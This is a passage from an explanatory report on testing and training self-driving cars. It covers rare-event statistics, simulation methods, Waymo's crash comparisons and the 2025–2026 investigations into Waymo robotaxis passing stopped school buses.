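The best reply is that a teenager has spent more than sixteen years learning how objects move, what people are likely to do and what a raised hand means before her first driving lesson. New drivers are also less safe than experienced ones, so tens of hours of practice are enough for a licence but not for the reliability a robotaxi company needs. This reply weakens the case against data as the main limit, but it also suggests that much of the useful experience need not come from driving. The pretrained image models described earlier are a modest example, since they handled new combinations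 better than a network trained from scratch.

Naumann and colleagues make a more specific case against simply recording more data, because they found a failure that persisted as the data grew 32-fold, from 256 to 8,192 hours. Someone who favours more data could reply that the study tested two routes in a simulator whose images differed from the training recordings, and that failures in Waymo's closed-loop tests kept falling with scale. The two results are hard to reconcile directly because the NVIDIA models they tested used camera input from a single moment, while Waymo's used five seconds of processed information about the traffic.

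DriveVLA-W0 examines whether a model learns more from the same recordings if it must also predict how the scene will develop, instead of learning only from the driver's actions. A recording contains a few numbers describing what the driver did and much more information about everything else, most of which ordinary imitation learning does not use. If this approach works, the quantity of data and the training method are not really separate limits.

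### Generated scenes

Developers also make rare scenes instead of waiting to record them. A learned simulator, which is a model trained on recordings, can generate new sensor data, such as a street scene with an added obstacle. Engineers can use its output as training examples, or let a driving system act inside the simulation and learn from what happens.

*OpenLongTail* starts with ordinary single-camera videos, which are plentiful online and often show unusual events. A generative model reconstructs the camera's path and produces matching views from the other cameras on a self-driving car. In the developers' own closed-loop tests, driving models trained with these scenes handled rare events better and succeeded in some cases that had previously failed.

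The gains depended on how closely the added scenes matched the rare events in the test. The developers write that effective scaling is "governed not by data quantity alone but by data distribution". This agrees with the image experiments, where new combinations helped more than extra pictures of old ones. The generated scenes still contain some visual errors and traces of the original cameras, and the tests also took place in a simulator, so the size of any benefit on real roads is unknown.

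Because OpenLongTail begins with real footage, it can include events that a company's own fleet never recorded. A simulator trained only on the fleet's data may be able to put a familiar animal on a familiar road, but if that data doesn't include a car entering deep water, the simulator could get the water's appearance and the car's response wrong. A driving model would then learn that mistake from thousands of examples.

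Waymo reports driving tens of billions of miles in simulation. It considers closed-loop simulation essential for rare events, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway, because the surrounding traffic has to react to what the driverless car does. The company gives no figure for how much this training has reduced failures on the road.

### Slower models for unfamiliar scenes

Knowledge from outside driving is another substitute for recordings of rare events. A vision-language model is trained on many kinds of images and text, which may include descriptions of police hand signals or burst water mains even if no car in the fleet has recorded them. Waymo uses such a model, trained with Google's Gemini, to supply what it calls "hints" about scenes far outside the standard training data, and gives the example of an officer directing traffic by hand after a collision.

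Waymo reports that these models reason well about a scene as a whole but are too slow for real-time control and judge positions in space poorly. Its cars therefore use a fast system to drive and a slower one to interpret difficult scenes. Waymo publishes no measurement of how many failures the slower system's hints prevent.

The car also has to act on a correct interpretation. A model may describe a hazard accurately and then plan a path that ignores it, which is the risk described in the title of a 2026 paper mentioned earlier, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*.

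This approach can help only with rare events that leave enough time to use it. A car waiting at a junction can usually take two seconds to work out what an officer wants. A car moving at 30 miles per hour travels about 27 metres in two seconds, so if a child runs into the road, the fast system has to respond with what it has already learned.

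## Testing a driverless car for events that almost never happen

A driverless car has to respond correctly the first time a child runs into the road, so its makers need to know in advance how often it will fail. The most direct way to find out is to drive the car in real traffic and count the failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take.

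### The arithmetic of test miles

Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. A car completes n miles without a failure with probability (1 − F)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−nF) when F is small. This probability falls to 5% when nF is about 3. If a car completes n miles without a failure, statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so.

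In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on their death rate down to that level. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

A clean record shows only that the rate is below some limit. Measuring the rate takes far more driving, because the precision depends on how many deaths occur during the test. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A margin of 10% requires 384 deaths and 35 billion miles. The table compares deaths with reported injuries, using RAND's formulas:

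| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles, deaths | Miles, injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate to within 10% | 35 billion | 499 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so researchers can learn a lot about injuries from a fleet long before they can learn much about deaths.

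The human death rate is now about where it was in 2013. It rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell back to 1.10 in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02. The first half of a year is usually safer than the second, so the fairer comparison is with the first half of 2025, when the rate was 1.05.

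Fleets have changed much more. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would have needed 12.5 years to reach 275 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now reports more than 4 million driverless miles a week. (Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives half that figure, but it also reports that Waymo's total grew by 50 million miles between its last two updates, three months apart, which fits the higher figure.) At 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles would take 16 months, 8.8 billion would take 42 years, and 35 billion about 170 years.

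Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles through June 2026. At the national rate for 2025, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely have shown that Waymo matches the national average. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

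These formulas also assume that the failure rate stays constant during the test. A software update or a move to a new city can change that rate, and miles driven before the change are then weaker evidence of how often the car fails now.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Rarity also makes it harder for a model to learn from the dangerous events that a fleet does record. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity. They distinguish it from another problem that driving models face, the older "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible situations grows explosively as the number of variables rises.

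At each step of training a neural network, the training algorithm computes how each example in a batch would change the network's parameters, then applies the average change. Liu and Feng divide the examples into critical ones, such as crashes and near misses, and ordinary ones, which they assume contribute nothing to safety on average. Each ordinary example still affects the parameters, and these effects cancel out only over a very large number of examples.

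Suppose that one moment in a million is critical and pushes a parameter up by 1, while each ordinary moment pushes it up or down by 1 at random. The correct average change is one millionth. In a batch of a million moments, the random pushes typically leave an error of about one thousandth, a thousand times the correct change. The batch would need a trillion moments to reduce the error to one millionth. If the engineers set the contribution of every ordinary moment to zero, a batch of a million moments is enough to reduce the error to that size.

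Liu and Feng prove more generally that ignoring the ordinary examples leaves the correct average unchanged and never increases the variance. If the typical size of a push doesn't depend on whether the moment is critical, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of critical moments, so by a factor of a million here. They expect that condition to hold best early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Once the network handles ordinary driving well, the pushes from ordinary moments may be much weaker, and the benefit would be smaller.

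Someone still has to collect a million moments to get the critical one, and then recognize it. Training requires near misses as well as crashes, because the model has to learn which actions avoided a crash. Much of a crash recording may also be uninformative if, for example, nothing dangerous happens until another driver swerves. Liu and Feng mention that Tesla looks for moments when the software would have acted differently from the human driver, but they say Tesla has given no details.

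They conclude that rare critical events, in an environment with many dimensions, are the "root cause" of the safety problem. The theorem supports part of this conclusion, because it helps explain why more hours of ordinary driving bring such slow progress and why, as they point out, a model may still learn badly even with enough examples of dangerous situations. If they are right, adding rare scenes mixed with ordinary driving in their natural proportions could fail to fix a problem that adding only the rare scenes would fix.

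However, the theorem doesn't show that other causes are minor. The NVIDIA models described earlier left the road on quiet highways, failing at the most common task in their training data. One of Liu and Feng's proposals is to install roadside sensors that warn a car about things it can't see, which would help even if the model learned nothing new. They also wrote in 2022 that driverless cars were still much less safe than human drivers, which no longer fits the evidence on Waymo's injury crashes.

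### Making rare events common in a simulator

In 2017 Kalra told a congressional committee that there was no proven, practical way to determine how safe driverless cars are before many people use them. Simulation is an alternative to road tests because a simulated crash hurts nobody. But if dangerous situations are as rare in the simulator as in real traffic, nearly every run ends uneventfully, and the tester needs as many simulated miles as real ones.

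Importance sampling gets round this by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, give the standard formula:

estimated probability = (1/N) × Σ I(gᵢ) × p(gᵢ)/q(gᵢ)

N is the number of simulated runs, and gᵢ is the set of conditions in run i. I(gᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in the rare event and 0 if it doesn't. Each run is weighted by p(gᵢ)/q(gᵢ), the probability of its conditions in real traffic divided by their probability in the simulation. If the simulation makes those conditions a thousand times more common than they are in real traffic, a collision in that run counts as a thousandth of a collision.

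In a cut-in, another car changes lanes in front of the car under test. Suppose that one cut-in in 100,000 is very close, that a tenth of the very close ones end in a collision, and that no others do. The collision rate is then one per million cut-ins. A tester who samples cut-ins at their natural frequency needs about 384 million runs to measure this rate to within 10%.

Suppose the tester makes half of the runs very close. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. Out of 10,000 runs, 5,000 are very close, and about 500 of these end in a collision. The estimate is 500 × 0.00002/10,000, or one in a million, which is correct. Its margin of error is about 9%, which would take hundreds of millions of runs to reach without this method.

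The best q would produce only runs that end in the rare event, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the probability the tester wants to know, so a single run would be enough. Nobody can construct this q without knowing that probability first, so in practice testers search for something close to it.

Sarkar and Czarnecki searched by modelling how other drivers behave. Their simulated drivers differ in how much weight they give to the gap they leave, the time remaining before a collision and their own speed. This gives eight types of behaviour, such as cutting in fast and close with little time to spare. An algorithm finds the type most likely to cause a dangerous event and then adjusts it. On cut-ins taken from recorded traffic, their method needed roughly a ten-thousandth of the effort of plain simulation. It was also 33% faster than the cross-entropy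 method, a standard way of searching for a good q. Testers can also see from the results which kind of driver causes the danger.

That test had only two variables, the other car's speed and the gap. On a city street, many drivers make many choices, and the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each choice. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most of these methods handle only short scenes with few road users.

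To see why, suppose that each ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average weight stays at 1 however many choices there are. But the average of the squared weight, which largely determines how many runs a tester needs, grows by a factor of 1.25 with every choice. It reaches 87 after 20 choices and about 5 billion after 100.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts itself according to the reward each one brings. Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, uses only critical moments to train the programs that control the simulated road users around the car under test. These programs learn which manoeuvres are most useful for testing the car. Leaving out the ordinary moments removes the noise described by Liu and Feng's theorem.

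Limiting the changes to critical moments also keeps the weights from varying too much. At all other moments, simulated drivers behave as real ones do, so p and q are equal and the ratio is 1. If only 5 of the 100 choices in the example are critical, the average squared weight is about 3 instead of 5 billion. A tester can then simulate long drives in heavy traffic, if the software identifies the critical moments correctly. If it treats a dangerous moment as ordinary, the danger stays as rare in the simulation as on the road.

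### Errors that the estimate inherits

A small margin of error in such a test covers only the randomness of the simulated runs, not mistakes in the simulator or in the assumed frequencies. In the cut-in example, the estimate is proportional to the assumed frequency of very close cut-ins. If they are three times as common as assumed, the true collision rate is three times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

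The frequency of very close cut-ins has to come from recorded traffic, where they are also rare. A dataset of 100,000 cut-ins would contain about one. With a single example, the 95% range for the true frequency runs from one in 4 million to one in 18,000. Measuring it to within 10% would take about 38 million recorded cut-ins. The tester therefore still needs rare data, but very close cut-ins are ten times as common as the collisions they cause, and they can be recorded in ordinary traffic without putting a driverless car at risk. Sarkar and Czarnecki's recordings cover several hours of driving, so their estimates of how often the most extreme behaviour occurs must come largely from the fitted model.

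A tester can also overlook a cause of collisions. The method gives correct results only if every condition that can lead to a collision has some chance of appearing in the simulation. Even then, the chance may be too small. Suppose one in a million ordinary cut-ins also ends in a collision, perhaps because the car sometimes misjudges a trailer. These collisions would about double the true rate, but a test with 5,000 ordinary cut-ins would almost always miss them. The tester would then report about half the true rate, with a margin of error of 9%.

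The simulated consequences can also be wrong. For example, other drivers may brake more promptly in the simulator than they really do. Liu and Feng acknowledge that errors in modelling behaviour create a gap between simulation and reality, and that even a small absolute error could be fatal when the behaviour has a probability of one in a million.

Testers can check a simulator against events common enough to measure, such as hard braking and near misses. Simulation is more trustworthy for comparing two versions of the software than for predicting a death rate, because many of the same errors affect both versions. A failure that appears in an imperfect simulator may still be real, so engineers can try to reproduce it on a test track. These are good reasons to use accelerated tests, but none of them makes the estimated crash rate more accurate than the traffic data behind it.

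### Events of a kind nobody has seen

A simulator produces only the kinds of event that someone has recorded or thought to include. Nobody can list the missing kinds, but engineers can estimate how often a fleet will meet one. Under the Good-Turing estimate, developed by the codebreaker Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before is about N₁/N, where N is the number of events seen so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

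This works because the next event on the road is in much the same position as an event removed from the record. If we remove one event, its kind is missing from the rest only if that event was the sole example, which is true of N₁ of the N events. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is therefore about N₁/N.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 300 kinds of event, such as a loose horse on a slip road, appear exactly once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 300/10,000, or 3%. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets an unusual event every 1,000 miles, it meets 4,000 a week, and about 120 are of kinds it has never recorded.

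Repeating the calculation as the record grows shows how quickly the chance of seeing something new falls. Suppose that after 100,000 events, 2,000 kinds have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is then about 2%, down from 3% with a tenth of the data. If the decline continues at the same rate, reaching 1% will take about 51 times as much data. This corresponds to a value of about 0.2 for a, the number in the earlier formula for the unseen share of driving that sets how quickly situations become rare. A company could estimate a from its own logs in this way, giving a mileage target such as Musk's 10 billion a basis that others could check.

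Like a coverage figure, the estimate depends on how finely engineers divide situations, so two companies can compare their results only if they classify events the same way. Unlike t-way coverage, it doesn't need a list of factors in advance. But someone still has to notice and record unusual events, and a car that fails to recognize smoke, for example, may not record it.

The estimate also assumes that future events come from the same sources as past ones. A company whose fleet has driven only in Phoenix can't use its logs to predict how many new kinds of event the cars will meet during their first winter in a northern city. The estimate doesn't measure danger either. A car may handle most new kinds of event well because they resemble familiar ones, or because slowing down is the right response to many of them.

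### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Its latest figures cover the 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, of which Waymo drove about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The approximate counts in the last two columns follow from the published percentages and differences:

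| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 86 | 92 | 6 |

The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused. Because there were so few serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement. The figures for all injuries are more precise.

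Waymo's reported reduction in crashes depends on how it estimates the human rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 56.7 million miles, uses police reports and state mileage data, matched to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driving. Clubic reports that Waymo also applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes because people don't report all of them. Without any correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three quarters.

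Reviewers have examined the method and the earlier results, but Waymo calculated the latest figures itself. Quartz (2026) mentions a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re and reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city streets Waymo has already mapped. According to Infobae, other critics argue that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. That objection matters to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car with automatic emergency braking, but less to a pedestrian, who shares the road with whatever cars people drive.

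The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published the most independent check in July 2026. Its study compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure.

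The study includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Robotaxi companies have to report any contact, so the researchers read the federal reports and judged which ones qualified. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that they kept 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles, so the result depends partly on that judgement. The researchers also relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, which it publishes voluntarily. They could not calculate crash rates for other companies, which don't have to disclose their mileage.

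### A good average and one bad combination

The overall reduction of 68% averages over large differences between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs, Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though the sample there was small. A city is a broad category, and a rare combination of conditions can differ from the average much more than a whole city does.

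Suppose a fleet meets one combination of situations every 100,000 miles and mishandles it every time. Over 271.3 million miles, it would fail about 2,700 times. If one failure in a hundred led to an injury, they would add 27 injury crashes to Waymo's 185, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 79%. The reduction would stay at 82% if none of the failures had hurt anyone so far. Infobae reports a similar criticism from Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who says overall safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down edge cases and minor incidents.

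The rule used for deaths at the beginning of this section also works for a single combination if we count encounters instead of miles. The table shows what Waymo's total mileage could establish about a combination that its cars had never mishandled:

| The fleet meets the combination once every | Encounters in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 0.1% |
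| 1 million miles | 271 | 1.1% |
| 10 million miles | 27 | 11% |
| 100 million miles | 3 | 63% |

The operator of a large fleet can learn from the fleet's own driving whether its cars reliably handle a fairly rare combination of situations, but for the rarest combinations even a perfect record is weak evidence. Failures are easier to establish than reliability, because if a car mishandles a combination in most encounters, a handful of encounters will reveal the problem if someone records them even when there is no crash.

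## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, extended from its side. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing while children get on or off, and in the autumn of 2025 they repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless cars doing this. None of the cars had hit anyone, so a crash record would not have revealed the problem.

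### A bus seen from the wrong side

The federal investigation began with a television report from Atlanta. NHTSA opened it on 17 October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes the incident of 22 September. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and along the left side past the extended stop arm.

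ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the car approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign "were not visible". If so, the failure began with what the sensors could detect. But the car drove along the left side of the bus, where the stop arm was, so the angle probably doesn't explain the whole manoeuvre. More training examples might also have helped, because children stepping off a school bus are a good sign that it is unloading even when its lights are out of view.

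### Two functions that failed together

Waymo later identified a different cause for many of the incidents and described it in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owns them all and had already finished updating their software on 17 November.

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. Another part predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed the prediction method in a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

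After that change, a car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing. Because of the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature for priority vehicles then overrode the stop for the flashing lights and moved the car forward to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

Each part could seem sound on its own. The feature had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, and making room for a bus is normally the right thing to do. Wrongly predicting that a bus driver wants to move does little harm if the car waits. As in the earlier example of the parked van and the oncoming car, the problem came from the combination, but here the parts that combined badly were inside the software.

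A coverage report on the training data would not have revealed this fault, because such reports measure road conditions, not software versions. A dataset with thousands of stopped school buses would have had the same coverage before and after the August release.

Waymo says it removed the fault by changing the priorities, so that clearing the way no longer outranks staying still for a school bus. That is strong evidence that coverage wasn't the main limit here. More data might have reduced the failure if the new prediction method was a learned model with too few stopped buses in its training set, but Waymo doesn't say whether it was. Better predictions would still have left the wrong priorities in place. A bus driver may want a car to move while the lights are flashing, and correctly predicting that could still have made the car move.

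Better tests might have caught the fault before the release, even if the training data didn't contribute to it. In regression testing, engineers rerun old tests on each new version to check that it hasn't lost an ability. A suitable test would put the car in front of a stopped school bus and require it to stay stopped until the bus's lights went off. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped could have missed the fault. The test should also be closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions affect the situation it faces next, because whether the car seems to be blocking a bus depends on where it has stopped.

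Waymo doesn't say which tests the August release passed. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for all tests related to these incidents and all related design changes since March 2020. It also asked how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to answer, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

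Waymo's monitoring of its fleet found the problem, though not quickly. In the first case it traced to this fault, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but NHTSA says that car stopped first, and Waymo doesn't say whether the two cases are the same. The update reached the last car eight weeks after 22 September.

### Violations that the recall does not explain

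Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour described in the recall. The school districts counted more violations, over longer periods:

| Who counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, recalled fault only | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin | Start of school year to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin | Start of school year to 1 December 2025 | 20 |
| Austin | Start of school year to 12 January 2026 | 24 |
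| Atlanta | May to early December 2025 | 6 |
| Atlanta | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |

The figure of 19 comes from *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the Austin Independent School District's lawyers. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports the twentieth violation, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives the total of 24. For Atlanta, the lower count comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) and the higher one from Education Week (2026).

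Waymo traced 12 citations to the recalled fault, so at least seven of the 19 violations in Austin were not among them. Atlanta's count starts in May, about three months before the August release, so the new prediction method can't have caused the earliest cases there. Waymo also says its engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars were passing them before the increase. No published evidence shows whether more data would have prevented those earlier failures.

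Violations also continued after Waymo began installing the update, which it did gradually between 5 and 17 November. The Austin lawyers complained that five had occurred after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district that updates were in place, and took this as proof that the updates weren't working. Some of the five may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet.

That explanation can't account for the 1 December violation, because the bus's lights had not just come on. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) quotes Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, as saying that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for "nearly a full minute" before the car passed. Waymo told FOX Business that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was present, but the district's letter describes an earlier case in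 which a student was still in the road.

The district's counts show only roughly how much the update helped. Austin's lawyers put the rate at 1.5 violations a week before 20 November. In the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January there were at least five, or about 0.6 a week, but those weeks include Thanksgiving and Christmas. If the schools were closed for three of them, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, and there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time even if the update had no effect.

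The district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. The pause would have narrowed the operational design domain and avoided most encounters with school buses without anyone having to find the cause of the violations. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

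### Recording the lights

Waymo and the district also collected new data together. In a statement that FOX 7 Austin published after the violation of 12 January, Waymo mentioned a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing the results. The statement gives no date for the collection, so it is unclear which of the violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January came before it.

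Bus lights could plausibly be a gap in training data. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so an active signal can look off in a single camera image. Software has to combine several images to tell the difference, and the speed and pattern of the flashing may vary between buses. Bright sunlight and an oblique view also make the lights harder to see.

Engineers can also fill this gap without waiting for the right traffic. Suppose they want to record five flash patterns, five viewing angles and five kinds of daylight. These make 125 combinations, but 25 well-chosen recordings can include every pair, such as a particular flash pattern seen from a particular angle. Making the recordings with a few borrowed buses might take days, while a fleet might need months to come across the same pairs on the road.

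The effort suggests that Waymo thought its cars might have trouble recognizing bus lights, although its recall report doesn't mention such a weakness. But outsiders don't know how Waymo used the recordings. It may have added them to the training data, kept them for tests, or studied them and changed something else. Comparing the number of violations before and after the collection can't settle the question, because the software and the procedures around it may have changed in other ways. The November update, for example, already included other changes to the cars' behavior around school buses.

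### A wrong answer from remote assistance

Investigators have published more about the violation of 12 January 2026 than about any other. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

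The car's software then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, but nobody was hurt.

It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry, so none of the conditions that made the earlier combinations rare, such as heavy rain or dusk, played a part. The car had also done the right thing until the agent replied.

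Waymo's November update addressed cars that move because the software concludes they are blocking another vehicle. This car moved after a person gave it false information, so the recalled fault may not have been involved. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No".

Missing data may still have contributed. If the software queried a remote agent because it couldn't tell whether the bus's lights were active, more recordings of bus lights might have made the query unnecessary. Better recognition would not have changed the outcome if Waymo's cars send this query at every stopped bus. NHTSA had asked in December what role remote assistance plays at school buses and what criteria an agent uses to let a car proceed.

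Waymo could also guard against a wrong answer without improving the car's perception. It could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a school bus, or keep the car still whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent says. Streetsblog USA recommends this kind of fixed limit on remote agents. Cars would sometimes wait longer than necessary, which seems a minor drawback when children may be crossing.

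Five human drivers passed the same bus. Four passed after the Waymo car stopped and before the agent replied, and one followed the Waymo car past it. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the company believes the November updates made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses.

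The public figures are not enough to show whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers around stopped school buses. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses, compared with 24 for Waymo. If both counts cover the same period, Waymo's cars account for about one violation in 300. They were safer than human drivers over that period only if they made up more than one in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. Calculating that share would require the encounter counts that NHTSA requested.

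Pickford also pointed out that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a fleet encounters many more stopped buses in a semester than one person does. But the cars share their software, so a fault can recur across the fleet until the company fixes it.

The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that passing a stopped school bus is safe. According to NHTSA figures reported by FOX 7 Austin, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, fewer than four a year nationwide. Human drivers illegally pass stopped buses thousands of times a year in a single city, so a death or serious injury would be unlikely among the few dozen known Waymo cases, even if each was as dangerous as a human violation.

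### Whether the remedy worked

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to a new recall, but opening one does not mean that the agency has found the remedy inadequate.

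Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if it worked fairly well. The recalled fault was widespread for only about two months before Waymo fixed it, while the later period may have been much longer, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between late 2025 and 2026. If there were 30 incidents in the ten weeks before the update and 40 in the forty weeks after it, most would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen from three a week to one. Still, the later incidents show that the update did not end the problem.

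The actual incident totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The public part of the filing lists eight citations from the Austin district. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. These are the districts' figures from late 2025, so they leave out later cases.

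The number of vehicles varies too. NHTSA estimated 2,000 when it opened its first investigation, Waymo recalled 3,067, and the new query covers 2,895. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles received the update, but according to Waymo's recall report, all 3,067 recalled vehicles did. The difference may be cars that Waymo had withdrawn by the time of the query.

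Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. If Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between then and early November, the old rate of 1.5 citations a week would have produced about 30. Zero citations in 20 weeks would put the 95% upper bound on the new rate at 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. This would be a large improvement, provided the district's cameras and police worked as before and Waymo's cars met as many buses.

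Citations can miss violations, because some buses have no camera and the police in some places don't pursue the case. Even if the improvement is as large as it appears, it could have come from the recordings of bus lights, new rules for remote agents, better tests or a change in the driving software. Only a controlled retraining test like the one described earlier could show what the recordings contributed.

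## Waymo robotaxis in floods, construction zones and hand-directed traffic

Waymo traced the fault behind its school-bus recall to two conflicting functions, so more recordings of buses would probably not have fixed it. In 2026 the company recalled its fleet over three other situations: flooded roads, closed freeway lanes, and junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's recall forms for floods and construction zones, so outsiders have to infer the causes from a few sentences about what the cars did.

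### Water that the car had detected

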